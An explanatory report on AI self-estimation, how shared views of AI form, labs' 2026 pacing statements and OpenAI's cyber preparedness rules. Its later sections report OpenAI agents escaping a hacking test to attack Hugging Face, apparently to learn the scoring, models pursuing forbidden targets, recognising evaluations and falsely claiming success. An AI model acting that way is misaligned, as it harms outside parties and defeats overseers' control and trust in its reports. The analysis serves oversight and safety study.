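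Even the models that improved retained nothing from one sequence to the next. Each of the 512 sequences began with an empty record, so Sonnet 3.5 had no more experience at the start of the last sequence than at the start of the first. A developer could save the results and include them in the next prompt, but someone would have to choose what to save.

The experiment also has a limitation that matters for newer models. The researchers had to turn off the models' private reasoning to get estimates before the work began, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its estimate.

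### Confidence during a long task

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for an estimate after every step of 499 longer software tasks, this time including reasoning models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of the other models.

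Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance that it would succeed:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
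| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a drop was not a reliable sign that the model had detected a mistake. Stopping the agent whenever confidence dropped would have discarded good work as well as bad. The second copy's confidence rose sharply once it saw a finished patch (a proposed change to the code). In one case, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an obscure browser setting. A copy that saw a plausible-looking patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

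The two studies differ on what happens partway through a task, possibly because Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy look for signs of confusion. Seeing its own work may also raise a model's estimate, since *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites evidence that models become more confident in an answer when shown that they gave it earlier. Research reviewed in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on how the question is worded.

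In an ordinary review, the reviewing copy gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the attempts that failed. Telling it to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches equally. Adjusting the ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to actual results made them much better calibrated. But the ordinary estimates distinguished good patches from bad only slightly better than chance, so the adjusted ones probably stayed close to 35% for nearly every task, which is accurate on average but little help in deciding which patches to check.

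### Which exam questions GPT-5 would miss

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-5 couldn't reliably tell which questions it would get wrong. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-5 had the highest average AUROC of the 21 models tested, 0.67, with scores from 0.60 to 0.73 across the four sets of questions. The average for all the models was 0.56.

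The researchers call this a critical lack of introspection, but they asked the models to predict how difficult students would find each question, not to predict their own mistakes. Each model saw the correct answer when it gave its rating. The researchers then checked whether the model had given higher ratings to the questions it got wrong when it took the test without the answers. A model could know its own weaknesses and still score badly on this measure, because students have different ones. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that people found hardest. GPT-5 also made only about 32 mistakes on the SAT reading and writing questions, which left few to predict.

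The study is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. It shows that a model's rating of how hard a question is for people poorly predicts whether the model will answer it correctly. The experiments on coding tasks are better evidence of overconfidence because the models in them judged their own success, or that of an identical copy.

### Advances after the cut-off

Models overrate themselves on coding tasks. Their training text describes weaker systems, so it should make them underrate themselves if it were the main influence on their estimates. Something else must therefore outweigh any effect of the training cut-off. A model may still be out of date about the field as a whole.

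Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time on advances after their cut-offs. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were much better at picking the method that would lead to an advance, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly from four options 79% of the time.

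The models also predicted dates that were too late. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, 13 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 months for GPT-4o. The choice of questions could explain part of this. Every advance on the list had happened by March 2026, so a sensible forecaster who expected some of them in 2025 and others in 2029 would appear to predict dates that were too late on average.

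One question avoids this problem because the researchers set it in advance. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6%. The researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, and the human experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred.

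Old training data doesn't explain most of these errors. Four of the models could be compared on advances from before and after their training cut-offs. On multiple-choice questions, all four did slightly better on the earlier advances, but on yes-or-no questions, two did slightly worse on them. Giving models more research from before their cut-offs helped but didn't close the gap. The study covers science in general, so it can't show whether a model underestimates its own abilities. There is little direct evidence on that, though there is a simple reason to expect it.

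### What retraining changes

Retraining is the only one of the three routes that alters the weights, so its effects reach every user and last until the next version. It could teach a model about its recent failures, but it may also change how often the model fails. Suppose a model solves 40% of some kind of task, and its developer trains it to give that figure as its success rate. If the same training raises the actual rate to 60%, the new version's estimate will be 20 percentage points too low at release.

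Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve its predictions about that behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had acted before. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models trained to predict their own responses had trouble with long ones, which suggests that agents may struggle to predict work that runs to hundreds of steps.

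Training a model for some other purpose may also change how it understands itself. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. The document gives no measurements of how far these effects extend to estimates of ability.

Newer AI models aren't reliably better at estimating their own abilities. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

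### When the agent and its colleagues disagree

Researchers don't seem to have run an experiment on a mixed team whose members estimate an agent's ability differently, but the measurements suggest what could go wrong. Suppose a manager expects an agent to complete half of a set of coding tasks, the agent estimates 73%, and the true rate is 35%, as with GPT-5.2-Codex. Checking a piece of work costs 1 unit and always finds a failure, while an unnoticed failure costs 3. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above one in three.

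The manager would check every task, at a cost of 100 units per 100 tasks. If she lets the agent decide when to ask for a check, it will estimate a 27% chance of failure and never ask, and the 65 failures will cost 195 units. She also overestimated the agent's success rate, but her estimate was close enough to lead to the right decision.

Asking more agents may not help. Kaddour and colleagues compared the three models' estimates before any work began. In 87% of cases, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Models' reports after the work can also mislead. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of simulated robots, every model that failed a task claimed success in at least some of its failed attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in all of them.

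The gap between the manager's view of the agent's ability and the agent's own estimate can also widen over time. The manager remembers last week's failures, but the agent starts each session with its original estimate unless someone has put the record of those failures in its prompt. A colleague who opens a new session will get the same 73%, with no sign that the manager has found it to be wrong. If the manager keeps a log, she can tell the team that an estimate of 73% from this agent has meant about 35% on this kind of work. That correction will hold until the developer replaces the model.

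## How separate revisions become a shared view

A manager who logs an AI agent's failures can correct her own expectations, but her colleagues will keep theirs until she shows them the log. Thousands of people may revise their views of AI in the same month, each for their own reasons, without knowing what anyone else has concluded. Economists who study institutions have a theory of how private revisions become a shared view.

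### Guesses, beliefs and rules

The theory of shared mental models began as a criticism of rational choice, the assumption that people know what is in their interest and act on it. Denzau and North (1993), in *Shared Mental Models*, argue that this assumption often fails when people face uncertainty rather than risk. Risk involves odds that can be worked out, as in roulette. An AI company deciding how fast to train its next model faces uncertainty, because nobody knows the odds. Denzau and North write that people in that position act partly on "myths, dogmas, ideologies and 'half-baked' theories".

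People who talk to each other, or grew up with the same culture, come to fill the gaps in similar ways. The 1994 version of the paper, quoted at length in *Ideologies and beliefs in Douglass North's theory* (Ambrosino and Fiori, 2018), defines an ideology as a shared framework of mental models that people use both to interpret the world and to prescribe how it should be arranged. "AI is a race" is an ideology in this sense, because developers who believe it see a rival's new model as a sign that they have fallen behind and conclude that they should train their next one sooner.

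*Learning, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Mantzavinos, North and Shariq, 2004) describes learning as a loop. A person forms an expectation from a mental model, gets feedback, and keeps, adjusts or drops the model. If feedback confirms the same model many times, it hardens into what the paper calls a belief. Beliefs form a system, and people become emotionally attached to it because it has served them well. The system then filters what they see next. When a belief fails, people first try an analogy with something familiar, and they build a new model only if the analogies fail too.

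Suppose a software company has seen AI models fail for years to write working exploits. It comes to believe that attackers need weeks to exploit a published flaw, and requires its engineers to fix serious flaws within 30 days. Its customers copy the deadline into their contracts, and auditors check that it is met. When a model like Mythos appears, the company may at first treat it as a better version of its existing automated scanners and keep the 30-day deadline.

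Mantzavinos and colleagues would call the deadline an institution, one of the rules of the game. An outside observer sees an institution as a regularity in how people behave, but to the people inside it is a shared mental model, and it affects behaviour only because they hold that model. Mantzavinos and colleagues describe a chain in which reality shapes beliefs, beliefs shape institutions, institutions shape policies, and policies have outcomes that change reality. People then interpret the new reality with the models they already had, so where a group ends up depends on where it started, which is called path dependence. Denzau and North add that a poor set of ideas can last a long time this way.

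### Why the change comes in bursts

Denzau and North compare ideologies to scientific paradigms as the historian Thomas Kuhn described them. For long periods, people make small changes to the accepted view. Inconsistencies build up, someone notices an implication that doesn't fit the old view, and people then quickly reorganise their categories. Ortoleva's analyst did much the same on her own when she kept her slow-progress model through a year of mild surprises and then dropped it in a day.

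A second reason groups move suddenly is that people watch each other. Ferguson (2019), in *Facing Uncertainty*, argues that mental models go through phases of stability and of rapid change, and that imitation can cascade from person to person during the rapid phases. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the logic in 1978. In a group of ten researchers who all privately think their company is moving too fast, one might say so regardless, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to nine. After the first speaks, the other nine follow. But if the second researcher is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, nobody follows the first.

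An anonymous poll would find ten worried people in each company. Public statements can therefore increase suddenly without many people changing their beliefs, and the absence of statements is weak evidence that nobody is worried.

### One technology, several pictures

People who work together can still understand their task differently. Psychologists have studied this in teams, usually by asking each member how the parts of a task relate and then comparing the answers. In a study published in 2000, John Mathieu and colleagues had pairs of students fly missions in a flight simulator. Pairs who understood the task and their teamwork more similarly coordinated better, and performed better as a result. But a shared understanding can be wrong, and two pilots with the same mistaken idea of where the runway is can coordinate well while flying to the wrong place.

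In 1994 Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash used the term "technological frames" for the assumptions a group makes about what a technology is, why the organisation has it, and how to use it from day to day. They studied a consulting firm that introduced Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. The technologists who brought it in expected it to change how consultants worked together, but many consultants took it for a personal tool, something like email. The consultants also had little reason to share what they knew, because they competed with each other for promotion.

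The split over AI predates the events of 2026. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to write rules that would hobble its competitors. He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought both men were sincere. He read Sacks as seeing gradual improvement and a healthy market, and Clark as seeing systems that might learn to improve themselves and that their makers didn't fully understand. A strange failure is a defect to fix if you think of AI as made, but a sign that there may be other undiscovered failures if you think of it as grown.

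Specialists have limited attention, so closing such gaps by learning what others know leaves them less for getting better at their own work. Mantzavinos and colleagues cite the economist Bertin Martens on this dilemma. A cryptographer and a legislator may therefore fail to understand each other even though both are behaving sensibly.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe a shared mental model directly. If an economist infers the model from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, no behaviour could count against the theory. The economist could explain a race between AI companies by saying they share a picture of AI as a race, and explain a slowdown by saying the picture has changed.

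Defenders of the idea of shared mental models have mostly answered criticism with proposals. Roy and Denzau (2020), in *Shared Mental Models*, modify the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own, to describe how people move from narrow thinking to a wider view. Shughart, Thomas and Thomas (2020), in *Institutional Change and the Importance of Understanding Shared Mental Models*, want economists to study entrepreneurs who act within shared models, instead of presenting themselves as outside policy experts. Neither proposal is a test of the idea. Researchers who study teams have a better approach, because they measure people's mental models first and the results afterwards. Something similar is possible for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about what share of its panel would call progress rapid directly measured what experts expect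 other experts to think, and a theory of shared views needs that kind of data.

A second objection, from Ambrosino and Fiori, is that North explains poorly how rulers push beliefs on the public through schools, the media and propaganda, or by changing what a familiar word means, though he explains well how ordinary people's beliefs become formal rules. They also think he exaggerates how uniform a culture is, since most countries have liberals, conservatives and socialists. An earlier critic, Williams, went further and described ideology as a tool governments use to protect values that serve them.

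Ambrosino and Fiori rightly think Williams overstated his case. North did describe formal rules that gave rise to informal ones, such as the unwritten influence that committee chairs acquired in the US Congress. He also wrote about "intellectual entrepreneurs of ideology", who offer people a new account of their grievances and a guide to action. Denzau and North noted that such a person may set off a sudden change to further their own goals. Their account lacks a method for telling when that has happened, and in AI the people with the most influence over the shared view also sell the product.

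### When private agreement isn't enough

Even if everyone came to hold the same view, they might not act on it. Suppose each of two AI laboratories would gain 3 if both slowed down, lose 3 if it slowed alone, and get 0 if it continued. If p is the probability that the other slows, slowing is worth

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

which is at least zero only when p is one half or more.

Now suppose both laboratories are worried and have these payoffs, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is worried. An unworried laboratory would never slow, so at those odds both continue. A mutual friend then tells A, in confidence, that B is worried. A infers that B still sees only a 40% chance that A is worried, so A expects B to continue and continues too. The friend then tells B, also in confidence, that A is worried. Each now knows that the other is worried, but neither knows that the other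 knows, so each still expects the other to continue, and both do.

Unlike private messages, a public statement fixes this. If both laboratories make one and each sees the other listening, the worry becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The probability p can then rise above one half even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology. But it may not, because two laboratories that are certain of each other's worries can still both continue if each expects the other to.

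The example is generous in one respect. It gives nothing to a laboratory that presses on while its rival slows, and in business that laboratory would probably gain customers. Call that gain g. Slowing now makes sense only if p is at least 3/(6 − g):

| Gain from continuing while the other slows | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 100% |

Above 3, no amount of trust is enough, and only a penalty for continuing would help. More rivals also make it harder. If a laboratory needs five others to slow down and gives each an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five slow down is 33%.

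Public statements are also weak evidence, because a rival can endorse slowing down without meaning it. Suppose a laboratory puts the probability p that its rival is sincere at 40%, and the rival then endorses slowing down. If a sincere rival would do so 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, for the good publicity, the endorsement raises p to 50%. If the insincere rival would do so 80% of the time, p rises only to 43%.

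### The letter and the first essay

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development. Employees can't postpone a training run, so the letter could affect a rival's estimate of p only indirectly, by making it awkward for their own managers to continue. It could have more effect inside the companies, where researchers who were worried might have assumed they were alone. Only a survey of the same people before and after the letter could show whether it also changed anyone's view of the technology.

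Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to the letter in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states.

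Amodei appears to have really changed his mind, at least by his own account. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But most of the evidence he cited was already public, including METR's investigation of the attack. The news for other companies was that the head of a leading competitor had accepted the conclusion and committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what anyone else did.

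Sam Altman quickly agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He added that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, OpenAI's leaders were already worried, and Amodei made it easier for them to say so. They may have been like Granovetter's researchers, waiting for a colleague to speak first.

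Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He then said, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This was nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for. Another Outlook India article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither reply endorsed the full plan. After reading the replies, a rival should have thought it more likely that OpenAI would admit evaluators, but hardly more likely that xAI would train more slowly.

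*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei too, but that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These negative replies also became common knowledge and made coordination less likely. Amodei had written that some of the most useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

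People who agreed with the essay didn't always picture the same event. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, but *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning* describes it as the misbehaviour of an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and The Indian Express calls it an OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment. A reader who thinks the two companies lost control of their own experiment will worry about sloppy research, while one who knows that agents broke into another company's computers has reason to worry that other organisations are also at risk.

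In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei can be sincere and still be an entrepreneur of ideology in North's sense. His company's position doesn't affect the merits of Amodei's argument about the Hugging Face attack, but it is relevant to who should decide how fast is too fast.

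### A delay announced twice

On 30 November Amodei published a more concrete sequel, which said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, puts the delay at six weeks or more and says no particular incident caused it. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research to make later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued.

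A delay, if it really happened, is better evidence of intentions than an endorsement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It also reports that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share-offering prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off training a new base model "for more than a month".

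The blog treats this as a point against Anthropic, but the filing also makes it more likely that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, as the author concedes. The sequel probably told careful readers nothing new about the schedule, since anyone could have read the filing in October and a rival's lawyers probably did. But after 30 November, every laboratory knew about the delay and could assume that every other laboratory knew.

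The delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in a longer slowdown. The company said it was using the time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment, and some of that work is useful whatever its rivals do. Suppose that benefit is worth 2 to the company. Anthropic would then gain 5 if both slowed and lose 1 if it slowed alone, so a one in six chance that the other would follow is enough. Anthropic would need far more confidence to begin a slowdown lasting years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that safety requires a slowdown of many years, which would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious.

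Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close. Some investors reacted to a different part of the essay, where Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

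In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had drawn them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the method and thinks the result is usually good. But he warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, which would lead the other company to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. In that case, the companies' shared view would rest on what recruits thought they were supposed to say.

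The promise about evaluators shows why Amodei no longer relies on example alone. Mowshowitz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in by December, but without an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. In the sequel, Amodei therefore calls for legislation covering risk assessments, audits and the pace of development. Unlike an essay, a law could reduce g in the table.

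### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

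NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained in the statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". So OpenAI, like Anthropic, had slowed down before it had any assurance about the others. That doesn't fit a game in which slowing down alone is always a loss. OpenAI's agents had just attacked other people's computers, and the company may well have thought that continuing would hurt it more than pausing.

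Altman wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", which suggests a change of mind, though, as with Amodei, the only evidence is his own word. The practical parts of the statement are easier to check. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which expresses a model's loss in predicting text as a number of equally likely choices. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, which rivals didn't have before. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports, so a limit of 2 could mean different things at two companies. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

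### Eight companies and a warning about encryption

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to encryption that could withstand a quantum computer. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a joint statement, which ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces. The companies asked organisations to adopt NIST's published standards as soon as possible, but gave no technical reason. The NSA cited only recent advances in cryptographic and mathematical research.

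Anthropic had just released its own research, produced with unreleased Claude models. One paper describes a method that would, in theory, let quantum computers solve some of the problems behind two of the new standards faster than earlier methods would. It works only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's security. But the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics both standards rely on, while three other papers raised its confidence in a related kind. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available.

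The published evidence gave a mild reason to doubt the new encryption, but the advice was to adopt it immediately. The two are compatible if the older encryption is in more danger than the new. A reader could infer that the agencies and companies knew something they weren't saying. Mowshowitz reports that Cloudflare's chief executive called the matter a big deal, which encouraged that inference. Mowshowitz decided to wait for more information before writing about it at length, but told his readers to upgrade anyway.

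Unlike the essays, the joint statement probably changed what many outsiders believed, because the issuers had access to work that outsiders hadn't seen. But outsiders had only the issuers' authority to rely on. The eight signatures also couldn't be counted as independent signals, since all eight signatories may have been responding to the same briefing. A security manager at a bank could reasonably conclude from the statement that the danger had grown, but not by how much.

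The statement's aim was also easier to achieve than that of Amodei's essays. Two computers can use a new form of encryption only if both support it, so a bank gains little by upgrading before its customers' browsers do and has no reason to hold out once they have. This makes g about zero. Google, Apple and Microsoft make most of the browsers, and Amazon, Cloudflare and Oracle run many of the servers they connect to. When these companies jointly announce that they are upgrading, the bank's manager can expect the other side of the connection to be ready, even if she never learns what alarmed them.

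## How developers revise their forecasts and safety rules

When a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can fix only the immediate problem or also change the rule that allowed it. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew this distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects its actions but keeps its rules and goals. Argyris compared this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room gets too cold. In double-loop learning, the organisation also changes its rules or goals, as if the thermostat could check and correct its own setting.

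Argyris and Schön distinguished the theory an organisation espouses from its theory-in-use, which observers must infer from what it does. An AI company's published safety policy is an espoused theory. How the company acts when a model alarms its own staff is better evidence of its theory-in-use.

### From forecast to decision

A developer makes its first forecast before training begins. Scaling laws can be used to estimate how well the next model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to hack, so safety staff extrapolate from earlier models' test results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company started planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

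High is one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the company has said it will act. OpenAI introduced its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

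OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability, and during development for a model with Critical capability. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Other developers have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy.

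The Critical rule calls for developers to have safeguards in place while training a model, but they can test the model only after at least part of that training. One solution is to act before test results reach the threshold. At AISI's estimated doubling rate, the 80% time horizon grows by about 39% in two months. A developer that tests every two months and wants safeguards ready before a model reaches a ten-hour horizon should therefore act on any result above about seven hours.

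OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, and the 2025 revision dropped the lowest two, Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, concedes that these arguably had no practical function, but argues that they helped people think about where a model stood. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes the revision's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

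### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's classifications rose from High to Critical in about seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's conclusion | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards for a High model |
| 7 August | Astra, in development | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused internal work that didn't meet new security controls |
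| 1 September | Astra | Critical | Limited advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Refused more high-risk requests by default |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company published its response in August, the day after it reached its conclusion. The test results had come in over the previous few days.

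OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence behind the September classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

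The definition requires "many" hardened systems, and these examples cover two. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but the classification depended on judgement. A stricter reader could have stayed at "cannot rule out" for longer.

### Who has to prove what

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company adopts the stronger safeguards unless it can show that the model doesn't need them. If failing to protect a Critical model were 50 times as harmful as adding needless safeguards, the safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeded about 2%. A company that instead treated a model as safe until tests made it 95% sure of the danger would leave the model unprotected even if it was probably Critical.

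The reversal also changes how much the company gains from good testing. Under a rule that demands proof of danger, a developer can go ahead whenever its testers fail to elicit a dangerous ability, so it has no reason to pay for better testers. Under the reversed rule, a developer that initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be Critical can get below 2% only with testers who would find the ability about 98% of the time when it is present, so it must either pay for such testers or accept the safeguards.

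OpenAI applies the same principle to its research systems. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

But a precautionary label gives people outside the company limited information. In February, readers could learn that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but not whether the company thought the model was 10% or 90% likely to have reached that level. If a developer treats every new model as High, the label stops distinguishing between them. The developer also still decides when it has ruled that level out.

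### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

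The attack upset some OpenAI employees. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes one who posts as Roon, who was "shaken up a bit" and hoped the company would make good use of "the rare gift of a warning shot". Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would.

The attack was hard to reconcile with the way OpenAI had been managing risk. The company had not rated any model Critical, the level at which its framework required safeguards during development. It concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in a research environment. A bank that bought only the public version would have been better protected from the model than Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

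OpenAI's rules mentioned misaligned models inside the company. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every training run or use of a model that involved tools. Argyris and Schön described this kind of gap between the principles an organization states (its espoused theory) and the ones it acts on (its theory-in-use).

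The incident also exposed a limit of capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do. The attack depended on what the agents tried to do and on hundreds of them working together. In response, OpenAI tested what models try to do by giving them very hard ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

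Astra's result of zero is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Astra may have recognised the test. Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it in its reasoning. By September, a test modelled on a famous incident would also have been easy to recognise.

### Pauses, and a model that missed the bar

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at Sol's level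 or above. This monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

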